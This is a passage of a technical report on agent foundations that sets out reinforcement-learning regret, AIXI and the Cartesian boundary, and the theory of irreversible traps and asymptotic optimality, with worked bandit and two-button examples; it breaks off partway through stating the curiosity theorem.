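# Irreversible traps and non-Cartesian daemons for agents embedded in their environment

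## Agents, environments and regret: the notions needed

Irreversible traps and non-Cartesian daemons are two problems in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, and in the learning theory it draws on. A trap is a situation that an agent can enter but not leave and that does lasting harm, so the agent cannot learn by trial and error which action was wrong. A non-Cartesian daemon is a harmful goal-directed process that arises inside the agent's own computations and affects the world other than through the agent's chosen actions. The two problems are connected when an agent assumes that its own thinking has no consequences. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy, who has worked on both problems, makes a version of this assumption as an approximation, supposing that running most programs has no irreversible harmful side effects. If a program does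 have such an effect, an agent can enter a trap by running it as part of its own thinking.

Stating either problem exactly requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards.

### The loop between agent and environment

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets up the model in its general form. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that takes the history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment $\mu$ takes the history and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible observation and reward. Leike's example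 is a robot whose actions are motor commands and network packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

In this set-up, the whole history can affect what happens next. Most of the theory restricts this by assuming a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the environment has states, the agent can see the current state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. A finite MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a table of transition probabilities and a reward for each state. Most Atari games fit this definition if the state is the last four frames of the screen. A trip to the supermarket does not fit if the state is only what the shopper can see there, because the shopper must also remember what is missing at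 home.

The agent does not know which environment it faces. It has a hypothesis class, the set of environments it treats as possible. A Bayesian agent also has a prior, which assigns these environments positive weights that sum to one. After each step, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of what just happened under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one again. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that a slot machine pays out 70% of the time and that it pays out 50% of the time. A single payout raises the weight of the first hypothesis from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or about 58%.

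A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected reward, averaged over the hypotheses with these weights. Leike and Hutter remark in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that agents following such a policy usually do well only if the true environment is among the hypotheses. Most theorems assume that it is.

### Regret, and what it means to have learned

Regret measures what the agent loses by not knowing the true environment. For a horizon of $T$ steps it is

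$$R_T(\pi,\mu) \;=\; \max_{\pi'}\, \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

The first term is the expected total reward of the best policy for $\mu$, which someone who knew $\mu$ could have written down in advance. The second is the expected total reward of the agent's own policy in the same environment. Regret is therefore never negative. Both totals are counted from the first step, so if an agent puts itself in a bad position, acting optimally afterwards does not remove the regret from getting there.

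The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the basic version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the algorithm picks one arm each round and observes only that arm's reward, which is drawn from a fixed, unknown distribution. An algorithm that always pulls the first arm never learns whether the second is better, but trying the second may yield less reward.

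In a bandit problem with two arms, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, so each pull of B loses 0.2 in expected reward compared with A. The best policy always pulls A and earns 700 on average over 1,000 rounds. A policy that chooses an arm by coin flip in every round earns 600 on average, so its regret is 100. Over a million rounds its regret is 100,000, because it never learns from experience and keeps losing an average of 0.1 per round.

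An explore-first policy pulls each arm $T^{2/3}$ times and then keeps pulling the arm with the better record. With 1,000 rounds, it first pulls each arm 100 times, and the 100 pulls of B add 20 to the regret. The chance that B looks better after this trial period is a fraction of one per cent, which adds less than one unit. With a million rounds, the policy first pulls each arm 10,000 times, which adds 2,000. The regret is only a hundred times larger over a thousand times as many rounds, so the regret per round falls from about 0.02 to 0.002.

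| Policy | Regret, A better, 1,000 rounds | Regret, A better, 1,000,000 rounds | Regret, B better, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin every round | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Explore first, then commit | about 20 | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Always pull A | 0 | 0 | 200,000 |

If regret $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$ (is "sublinear"), then $R_T/T$ shrinks towards zero, and the agent's average reward per step approaches that of a policy built with full knowledge of the environment. Theorists therefore treat sublinear regret as learning. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses it to give a precise meaning to the phrase "the agent learns the environment".

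The last row of the table shows why the criterion needs a hypothesis class. A policy that always pulls A has no regret when A is the better arm, even though it has learned nothing. If the payout rates are swapped, it loses 0.2 per round forever. The criterion therefore requires a single policy to achieve sublinear regret in every environment of the class. A single recipe that takes $T$ as an input, such as explore-first, is also allowed. Leike calls a class of problems learnable when some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret.

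Some algorithms do better than explore-first. For a fixed pair of arms, the regret of a good algorithm grows only as the logarithm of $T$, and *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives that rate as the lower bound too. If an opponent may choose the payout rates after seeing $T$, and makes the arms hard to tell apart, the lower bound rises to the order of $\sqrt{kT}$ for $k$ arms. Both rates are sublinear, so bandits are learnable. But a bandit is an MDP with a single state, so a bad pull lowers the reward for that round without affecting what the agent can earn later. An environment with traps lacks this property, so an agent there can't rely on trying actions to learn which are best.

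### Discounting in place of a horizon

A fixed horizon is awkward for an agent with no natural end date, and an infinite sum of rewards may diverge. The usual solution is to choose a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward $n$ steps from now by $\gamma^n$. Multiplying the sum by $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to one, so the total value again lies between 0 and 1.

A discount factor also sets a horizon, though not a sharp one. Leike defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that covers all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total discount weight. For a constant discount factor this is $\log \varepsilon / \log \gamma$, rounded up. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 99% of the weight falls in the first 459 steps; with $\gamma = 0.999$ it takes 4,603. Moving $\gamma$ towards 1 therefore lengthens the horizon, as increasing $T$ did before. Kosoy defines regret as the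 best policy's normalised discounted value minus the agent's. The counterpart of sublinear growth is that this difference goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The policy may change with $\gamma$, so an agent that plans for 4,603 steps can explore for longer than one that plans for 459.

### AIXI and the Cartesian boundary

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the standard model of an agent whose hypothesis class excludes almost nothing. The class contains every computable environment, meaning every one that a computer program could simulate (for technical reasons the formal class is slightly larger). AIXI's prior formalizes Occam's razor by giving each environment $\nu$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment that needs ten more bits is about a thousand times less likely at the outset.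 Program length depends somewhat on the programming language, so each choice of language (formally, of reference machine) defines a different AIXI.

For each available action, AIXI considers every observation and reward that might follow, weighted by the current mixture of hypotheses, then the best action after each of those, and so on up to the limit set by its horizon or discount. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because the calculation already includes the value of what the agent would learn from an action and could use later.

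AIXI cannot be built, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) names its uncomputability as the main obstacle. The paper also presents AIXI as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence, defined as expected reward over all computable environments weighted by simplicity. AIXI scores highest by construction, because the measure averages over the same prior that AIXI maximises against. Leike, who studied how much depends on the choice of prior, concludes that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence, and recommends it as a description of what a powerful learner does rather than as a plan for building one. This report uses AIXI in that way, to show which difficulties remain when limits on computing power are removed.

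Learning theorists usually adopt, without comment, AIXI's assumption that the agent and the environment are separate and affect each other only through the agent's actions and the observations and rewards it receives. This assumption is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division between mind and body. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game is simulating the player. Nothing that happens in the game can overwrite the player's policy.

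As Leike notes, the assumption is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. It is false for a robot, because the robot and the processor that computes its policy are physical parts of the world the robot is trying to predict. Such an agent is called an embedded agent. In the formalism, an environment is a function only of the history and the latest action. Its inputs do not include which programs the agent ran before it acted, how long they took or how much heat the processor gave off. No hypothesis in the class, however complicated, can make the next observation depend directly on these things, so the agent cannot consider the possibility that its own computation directly affects what it observes.

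*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI is uncomputable, because AIXI itself is, and so lies outside the first AIXI's hypothesis class. Theorems that assume the true environment is in that class therefore do not apply.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees in each environment

"This agent has low regret" can mean two things. A per-environment guarantee, which statisticians call frequentist or worst-case, bounds the regret in every member of the hypothesis class. An average-case guarantee bounds only the Bayesian regret, in which each environment counts according to its prior weight $w(\nu)$:

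$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, R_T(\pi,\nu).$$

A policy can have low Bayesian regret but high regret in one of the possible worlds. In the two-arm example, the policy that always pulls A has a regret over 1,000 rounds of 0 in the world where A is better and 200 in the world where B is better. If the prior gives these worlds probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the policy's Bayesian regret is only 0.2.

A regret bound that holds in every environment also bounds the average regret, since an average cannot exceed the maximum. Conversely, because regret is never negative, the regret in any one environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that environment's prior weight. With $N$ equally likely hypotheses, this multiplies the bound by $N$, and Kosoy accepts that factor to turn her average bound into a worst-case one. The conversion preserves the growth rate. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning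 via Posterior Sampling* (2013) uses this argument to extend a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$, nearly unchanged, from the average to any family of MDPs with non-zero prior probability. But the constant may become too large to be useful. Under AIXI's prior, even an environment that can be described by a very short program of 100 bits, and no shorter one, would multiply the bound by about $10^{30}$.

If the prior expresses everything the agent knows, average performance over that prior seems to be the only thing to optimise. Kosoy replies in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the agent has only one universe to perform in, and good results across a large ensemble of imagined worlds do not explain why it would do well in this one. She adds that learning which of several hypotheses is true means coming to act optimally when that hypothesis holds, which is a per-environment property. She also notes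 that humans, whom evolution selected for gathering berries and running from lions, turned out to be able to design rockets. She takes this as a hint that some guarantee beyond the average is at work, though one species is weak evidence for such a guarantee.

Bayes-optimality does not supply the stronger guarantee, even in a bandit, where no mistake has lasting effects. The following example belongs to a class given by Leike. The first of 101 arms always gives a reward of 0.999. Exactly one of the other hundred always gives 1, the rest give nothing, and the agent considers each of the hundred equally likely to be the good one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal policy pulls the first arm forever, because a search would forgo about fifty rounds of reward on average and gain only 0.001 per round afterwards. The agent never finds the best arm, whichever it is, and its undiscounted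 regret grows linearly, reaching 1,000 over a million rounds, compared with about 50 for a single search at the start. Undiscounted regret can fairly be criticised for counting distant rewards to which the agent's discount factor gives almost no weight, which is why results about learning let $\gamma$ approach 1 instead of holding it fixed.

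## What makes a situation a trap

Unlike a bad pull in a bandit, an action in an MDP with several states can change how much reward the agent can get later. The action leads into a trap if it causes the agent to keep losing reward forever, however well the agent acts afterwards.

### Long-run value

Kosoy gives this idea an exact form. Let $V(s,\gamma)$ be the highest normalised discounted value that any policy can get from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a,\gamma)$ be the highest value when the agent must take action $a$ first and may do as it likes afterwards. Both depend on how far ahead the agent looks, so Kosoy lets the discount factor approach 1:

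$$V^0(s) = \lim_{\gamma\to 1} V(s,\gamma), \qquad Q^0(s,a) = \lim_{\gamma\to 1} Q(s,a,\gamma).$$

With finitely many states and actions, both limits exist, and $V^0(s)$ is the best average reward per step that the agent can get from $s$ over an unlimited run. A finite stretch of bad rewards does not change this average. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ enters a trap if $Q^0(s,a) < V^0(s)$. If the gap is 0.3, regret grows by about 0.3 with each step after that.

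The same test works for transitions. A move from $s$ to $s'$ leads into a trap if $V^0(s') < V^0(s)$. No later policy can make up the difference on average, because $V^0(s')$ already assumes the best possible play from $s'$. The tests for actions and transitions agree when each action has only one possible result, but they can disagree when results are random, because an action that passes the first test can still lead to a state with lower value.

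A situation is a trap if it permanently lowers what an agent can earn per step, however slightly. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step. A fire stops it for 5,000 steps, after which it works as before. A permanent scratch on its lens lowers its earnings to 0.999 per step. The machine loses 5,000 to the fire, but $V^0$ stays at 1, so the fire is not a trap. The scratch is a trap because it lowers $V^0$ to 0.999, although the total loss from it exceeds the loss from the fire only after five million steps. If the machine is due to run for 10,000 steps, the fire does far more harm. The definition therefore suits theorems about learning in the limit, but it is a poor guide to which danger to worry about first.

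### Irreversible, slow and repairable changes

A door that locks behind the agent is an irreversible change, but it is harmless if the rooms on both sides are equally good, because $V^0$ stays the same. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses "traps" as another name for irreversible transitions in general, which is broader than Kosoy's formal definition.

To tell a permanent loss from a slow recovery, theorists use the diameter of an MDP. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, writes it as

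$$D(M) = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\text{number of steps from } s \text{ to } s'\right].$$

Each ordered pair of states has a shortest average travel time from the first state to the second, achieved by the best policy for that trip. The diameter is the longest of these times.

A robot on a ledge earns 1 per step. If it falls into the pit below, it earns nothing, and each attempt to climb out succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$. Falling takes one step and climbing out takes $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average, so the environment's diameter is $1/\varepsilon$. The normalized discounted value of being in the pit is $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)$.

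| Chance of climbing out per step | Diameter | Value in the pit, $\gamma = 0.999$ | Long-run value $V^0$ in the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.909 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

As the chance of escape shrinks, the diameter grows without limit, but $V^0$ stays at 1 until the chance is exactly zero, and only the last row is a trap. The discounted value falls smoothly, and for an agent with $\gamma = 0.999$, a pit that takes a million steps to leave is almost as bad as one with no exit.

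Kosoy also estimates the loss from a non-fatal error using how steeply $V$ changes with $\gamma$. The normalised loss is at most roughly $1-\gamma$ times the steepest slope of $V$ between the agent's $\gamma$ and 1. In the pit that slope is $1/\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.999$ the estimate is 0.1, compared with a true loss of 0.091.

Guarantees for learning algorithms also weaken as the diameter $D$ grows. *REGAL* (2012) cites an algorithm whose regret, in an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, is of order $D S\sqrt{AT}$ after $T$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With two states, two actions and a diameter of a million, this bound drops below $T$, the most any policy could lose, only after about eight trillion steps. If the diameter is infinite, the result gives no bound.

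The diameter can be infinite even when there is no trap. In the Atari game Breakout, a wall of bricks with a hole in its middle is a valid image, but no sequence of moves produces it from a full wall. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) uses this example to show how easily a designer can include states that the agent can never reach. Each such state makes the diameter infinite without endangering the agent. *REGAL* replaces the diameter with a smaller quantity, the span of the optimal bias, which is the most that the starting state can change total reward under optimal play. For the locking door between equally good rooms, the diameter is infinite and the span is zero, while for the pit both are $1/\varepsilon$.

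Repair by someone else can also turn a trap into a delay. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, mention a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach and cannot bring it back. They model outside help as a probability $\varepsilon$, at each step, that someone returns the environment to a starting state. The arm's situation is then like the pit in the example above, with the person as the way out. They estimate that ordinary training resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, while a person who checks in every few hours or days corresponds to a reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. Once the model includes that person, the push is no longer a trap, but the arm may wait up to a million steps for help.

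### Communicating, ergodic, multichain, recoverable

Several technical terms describe which states an agent can reach from which others. In the table, a fixed policy is one that depends only on the current state.

| Term | Condition | Rules out traps? |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every fixed policy keeps returning to every state | Yes |
| Unichain | Every fixed policy settles into a single set of states, the same one from any start | Yes |
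| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from one to the other | Yes |
| Weakly communicating | As communicating, except for some states that the agent leaves for good under every policy | Yes |
| Multichain | There may be several separate sets of states, with different best rewards | No |
| Recoverable | The loss from having acted badly until time $t$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows | Yes, if the horizon grows |

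In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), every ergodic MDP is unichain, every unichain MDP is weakly communicating, and the multichain class includes all three. Communicating MDPs are also weakly communicating. In a weakly communicating MDP, the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, so no action can lower it.

The term "ergodic" causes the most confusion. A robot that can walk between any two rooms, but can also stand still, is in a communicating MDP that is not ergodic, because the policy of standing still never visits the other rooms. For this reason, Boone calls the communicating assumption much weaker than ergodicity. But Sharma and colleagues call an environment "ergodic" if the agent can reverse any transition, which is true of the robot's rooms. Leike defines "weakly communicating" the way most other authors define "communicating".

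A multichain MDP may contain no trap, since its separate parts may be equally good or the agent may be unable to reach the worse ones. One can check for traps if the transition probabilities are known. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a procedure that splits a multichain MDP into communicating parts and transient states, which the agent visits only a finite number of times on average. Computing the best average reward in each part then shows which actions commit the agent to a worse part. A learning agent cannot run this check in advance because it does not know the transition probabilities.

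Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, achieves sublinear regret without prior knowledge of which states are reachable, assuming that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Their claim to handle every finite MDP depends on this assumption. It lets the agent undo anything it does, so the algorithm handles unreachable states, but the agent never encounters a trap.

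Leike defines recoverability in terms of value. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy until time $t$, then switches to the optimal policy. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the agent's remaining value and what it would have had by acting optimally all along goes to zero as $t$ grows. The locking door is recoverable in this sense, although it makes the MDP non-communicating. Recoverability also depends on the discounting. With a fixed $\gamma$ of 0.999 and a pit that takes 1,000 steps to leave, an agent still in the pit at time $t$ has lost half its remaining value, however late $t$ is. If the horizon lengthens over time, that loss shrinks towards zero, and Leike notes that every finite communicating environment is then recoverable.

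### Non-ergodic rewards

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "ergodic" to rewards instead of states. A reward process is ergodic in this sense if the average over one endless run equals the average over many parallel runs. In the paper's main example, a player starts with 100 and stakes everything on a fair coin in each round. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%.

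After two rounds the player has 225, 90, 90 or 36 with equal probability. The mean is 110.25, a gain of 5% per round, but three of the four results are losses. After 100 rounds the mean is about 13,000, while a player with the typical 50 heads and 50 tails has $100 \times (1.5 \times 0.6)^{50}$, or about 0.5. The mean is high because a few players make enormous fortunes, but most players lose nearly all their money.

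Even so, this bet contains no trap like the pit. A player who is down to 0.5 can switch to staking a quarter of their money, which typically gives growth of about 0.6% per round, and be back at 100 after roughly 850 rounds. Each lost round permanently leaves the player with 40% less than if they had sat it out, but they can still grow what remains at the same rate. We can't use Kosoy's test to decide whether the lost money or the unchanged growth rate is what matters, because the test requires rewards between 0 and 1 and wealth has no upper limit. If the smallest permitted stake is one unit, however, a player with less than that can never bet again, and ruin becomes a trap.

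The two ideas overlap more clearly in Baumann and colleagues' opening example of a delivery robot. A safe route earns 80 points per trip. A shorter route through a crowd earns 90, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The short route averages about 89 points per trip, and a robot that always takes it collects about 8,900 points on average before it is destroyed. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning. Each trip through the crowd leaves the robot with only 99% of its long-run value on average, so taking the short route enters a trap by Kosoy's criterion, even though the robot survives 99 trips in 100.

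A robot that knows these odds and maximises expected reward will choose the safe route if it looks about a dozen trips ahead, so its problem is a short horizon. Looking further ahead does not help in the coin bet, because staking everything gives the highest expected wealth at every horizon. The bettor's problem comes from averaging over runs, so a solution to one problem may not help with the other.

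A trap can also have ergodic rewards. An agent stuck in a state that always gives a reward of 0 has an average reward of 0 both over time and across runs, so its rewards are ergodic. Ergodicity describes the rewards under a single policy, but identifying a trap requires comparing them with the rewards a different policy would have produced.

### The two-button world

The standard example of a trap that no learner can avoid has two buttons, and the agent must press one of them at the first step. In environment 1, button A gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and button B gives 0 forever. Environment 2 swaps the buttons. The agent observes nothing before pressing that would tell it which environment it is in. Leike credits the example to Hutter and calls the two results heaven and hell.

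The agent has nothing to observe, so policies differ only in the probability $p$ of pressing A. In environment 1, the best policy earns $T$ over $T$ steps and the agent earns $pT$ on average, so its regret is $(1-p)T$. In environment 2, its regret is $pT$. These regrets add up to $T$ for every $p$, so the larger is at least $T/2$.

| Probability of pressing A | Regret in environment 1, $T = 1{,}000$ | Regret in environment 2, $T = 1{,}000$ |
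|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 |

Pressing at random gives the lowest worst-case regret, 500, but this regret still grows in proportion to $T$. No policy has sublinear regret in both environments, so a hypothesis class that contains both is not learnable.

The agent learns which environment it is in from a single press. If the buttons were bandit arms and it could choose again in every round, it would press one at random and then use the right button in every later round, with an average regret of 0.5. The other 499.5 is entirely due to the first press being final.

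### A fair coin inside the environment

The two environments can be replaced with one in which a fair coin toss, made inside the environment as the agent presses, determines which button is good. Regret compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. Even someone who knows this environment completely can't predict how the coin will land, so every policy earns $T/2$ on average and regret is zero for either button. By Kosoy's test, neither press enters a trap, since $V^0$ at the start and $Q^0$ for both buttons all equal 1/2. Yet half of all runs end in a state that gives no reward from then on.

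An agent that gives equal prior weight to environments 1 and 2 has the same chances, yet its Bayesian regret is 500 over 1,000 steps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains that, in general, expected reward depends only on the overall mixture of possibilities, while Bayesian regret also depends on how one divides that mixture into hypotheses. Kosoy calls uncertainty about which hypothesis is true "epistemic" and chance within a hypothesis "aleatoric". Whether pressing a button on the panel enters a trap therefore depends on whether the theorist treats the uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric.

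At first sight, this looks like a defect in the definition. A theorist could eliminate any unlearnable class by merging its hypotheses into a single environment, where the Bayes-optimal policy automatically has zero regret. An agent stuck with nothing would be no better off.

The two descriptions disagree only about facts that the agent has no means of checking. Suppose we change the example so that the coin landed before the agent arrived, and the agent may spend one step, without reward, opening the panel to look at the wiring. Even in the single-environment description, the best policy now looks first and earns $T-1$. Pressing blindly has a regret of $T/2 - 1$, or 499 over 1,000 steps, and it enters a trap by Kosoy's test because $V^0$ has risen to 1. A blind press is therefore a mistake under either description when the agent can find out the missing fact before acting.

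For such facts, the two-environment description compares the agent with someone better informed than it could be. This comparison is useful if an engineer has seen the wiring, because the 500 units of regret measure how much the engineer's advice would be worth. If the coin lands only after the press, nobody could have given that advice, so the regret should be zero. Kosoy similarly proposes counting random passwords, which an agent can discover only by brute force, as chance in the world rather than as something the agent has failed to learn.

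So the dependence on description is acceptable for judging whether the agent made a mistake, but it is a weakness for measuring how often the agent is ruined. Regret in the coin environment is zero even though half the runs end in ruin. The long-run value of the states does reflect the harm, because it falls from 1/2 to 0 in every losing run and stays there.

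## What traps make impossible for a learning agent

No policy has sublinear regret in both of the two-button environments, so no policy has it on any larger class that includes them. A short program can simulate either environment, so both belong to the class of all computable environments, and no algorithm can learn that class. More computing power does not help, because the agent can find out which environment it is in only by pressing a button.

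The real world contains many choices of this kind. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of jumping off a cliff, and adds that the problem is especially serious when the environment contains other agents, because they have memory. Cheating once can be a trap if a trading partner never again deals with anyone who has cheated.

### Episodic resets and the assumption of no traps

According to Kosoy, most published regret bounds avoid the problem either by assuming that the environment has no traps, for example by requiring a communicating MDP, or by dividing time into episodes.

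In the simplest episodic setting, the environment returns to its starting state at the end of each episode. Suppose the two-button world runs for 1,000 steps in ten episodes of 100. The agent presses at random in the first episode, sees the result, and presses the right button in the other nine. Its average regret is 50, compared with 500 when the first press is final. Resets limit the loss from any mistake to one episode, but only if the world really restarts.

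Other episodic results need no reset because they define regret differently. Regret in each episode is measured against a policy that made the same choices as the agent in all earlier episodes and acts optimally in the current one. Suppose the agent presses the wrong button at the first step and nothing resets. The first episode adds 100 to its regret. The other nine add nothing, because even the best policy would earn nothing from the agent's new position. The total is 100, although the agent has lost 1,000 compared with the best policy from the start. An agent can therefore have sublinear regret of this kind even after ruining itself. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed to achieve such sublinear regret on sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they have a phase of random exploration.

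Both approaches suit a program that trains in a simulator, where it can simply restart after a crash. Kosoy gives spaceship control, surgery and rescue work as examples of tasks they do not suit when no simulation captures enough of the physical world for training. Assuming there are no traps means assuming that no mistake is fatal, while the episodic approach accepts many fatal mistakes during training.

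### Acting optimally from the present position

A weaker standard compares the agent with the best policy from its present position instead of the best policy from the start. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions. Let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the highest normalised discounted value that any policy can get in environment $\mu$ after history $h_t$, and let $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ be the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

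$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t\to\infty,$$

with probability 1 when chance is involved. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can go on making bad mistakes forever, provided that they take up a shrinking share of its time. In a bandit problem, an agent that pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better arm otherwise, is weakly but not strongly optimal.

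Under either definition, an agent that has pressed the wrong button counts as optimal from then on, because every policy earns no reward after that. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem and regard it as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in non-ergodic environments.

AIXI fails to meet even the weak standard. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would meet it, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal on the class of all computable stochastic environments. Such an agent may eventually stop exploring because it expects more reward from its current behavior than from another experiment.

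*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and spreads the rest over all possible values of $i$, with 1/4 on $i=0$. Its discount factor is 0.9. Trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that action 1 will never give a reward is now 102/103, and one more try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent returns to action 0 permanently. If action 1 starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent still gets 1/2 per step forever when it could get 1.

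Lattimore and Hutter also proved three limits for agents in deterministic computable environments. First, with any computable discounting, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. Their proof starts from an environment in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. After some point, a strongly optimal agent never again chooses "down" for a long unbroken stretch. The proof then changes the environment so that, after that point, a long stretch of "down" unlocks a reward of 1, which the agent never finds. Second, no computable policy is even weakly optimal, because a computable environment can run the policy's program and give a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. Third, if the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, no policy at all is weakly optimal. To learn enough, the agent must keep exploring for whole horizons at a time, which takes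 up a fixed share of its life.

Leike stresses that these limits apply only to deterministic policies. A policy that explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ has a one-in-a-million chance of exploring at step one million, yet it explores infinitely often. The proof that uses "up" and "down" requires a step after which the agent makes no more long stretches of "down". A randomised policy need not have such a step, because it can keep making long stretches forever while the chance of starting one at any given step shrinks towards zero. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that one randomised policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, which requires the expected gap to go to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, then showed that an agent called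 Inq meets the strong standard. Of the agents in the table, only Lattimore and Hutter's is restricted to deterministic environments.

| Agent | When it explores | Asymptotic optimality | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Only when exploring has the highest expected reward | None | |
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | In random bursts that slowly get longer | Weak | Constant discount factor |
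| BayesExp | For a whole horizon, whenever it expects to learn more than a falling threshold | Weak | Grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | By drawing a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and following the best policy for it for one horizon | In mean | None |
| Inq | At random, more often when it expects to learn more | Strong | Bounded |

### Recoverable environments

Asymptotic optimality and low regret differ because regret includes the cost of getting into a bad position. Leike's recoverability assumption, introduced above, makes that cost shrink over time. In symbols, it is

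$$\sup_\pi \left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_\mu\!\left[V^*_\mu(h_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\!\left[V^*_\mu(h_t)\right]\right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for $\mu$ and $\pi$ may be any other policy, however bad.

Leike proves that any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean in a recoverable environment also has sublinear regret there. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. The theorem requires that the discount weights are all positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

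A constant discount factor meets these conditions, but with it, even a pit that the agent can climb out of makes the environment unrecoverable. Leike instead gives step $t$ a weight of $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$. At step 10,000, 99% of the remaining weight falls within about the next 940 steps, and at step 1,000,000, within about the next 9,230. This horizon grows without limit but shrinks as a share of the agent's age.

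The converse of the theorem is false. An agent that pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has logarithmic regret, but it is not asymptotically optimal in mean because its value falls below the optimal value again at each of those steps. Without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret, since it may accept a small reward now that causes a permanent loss beyond its horizon. Leike and colleagues call recoverability unavoidable for their regret bound. The assumption allows environments that are not MDPs, but it still excludes lasting harm.

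### The curiosity theorem

Inq's guarantee holds in every computable environment, including those with traps. Cohen and colleagues showed in their 2020 paper that an agent with such a guarantee, such as a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, must keep trying everything it can. If one of those things can destroy it, the agent will eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself.

1. The agent is certain to become optimal, in the sense above, in whichever computable environment it faces.
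2. In the true environment, the agent's value does not approach 1, the maximum. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.
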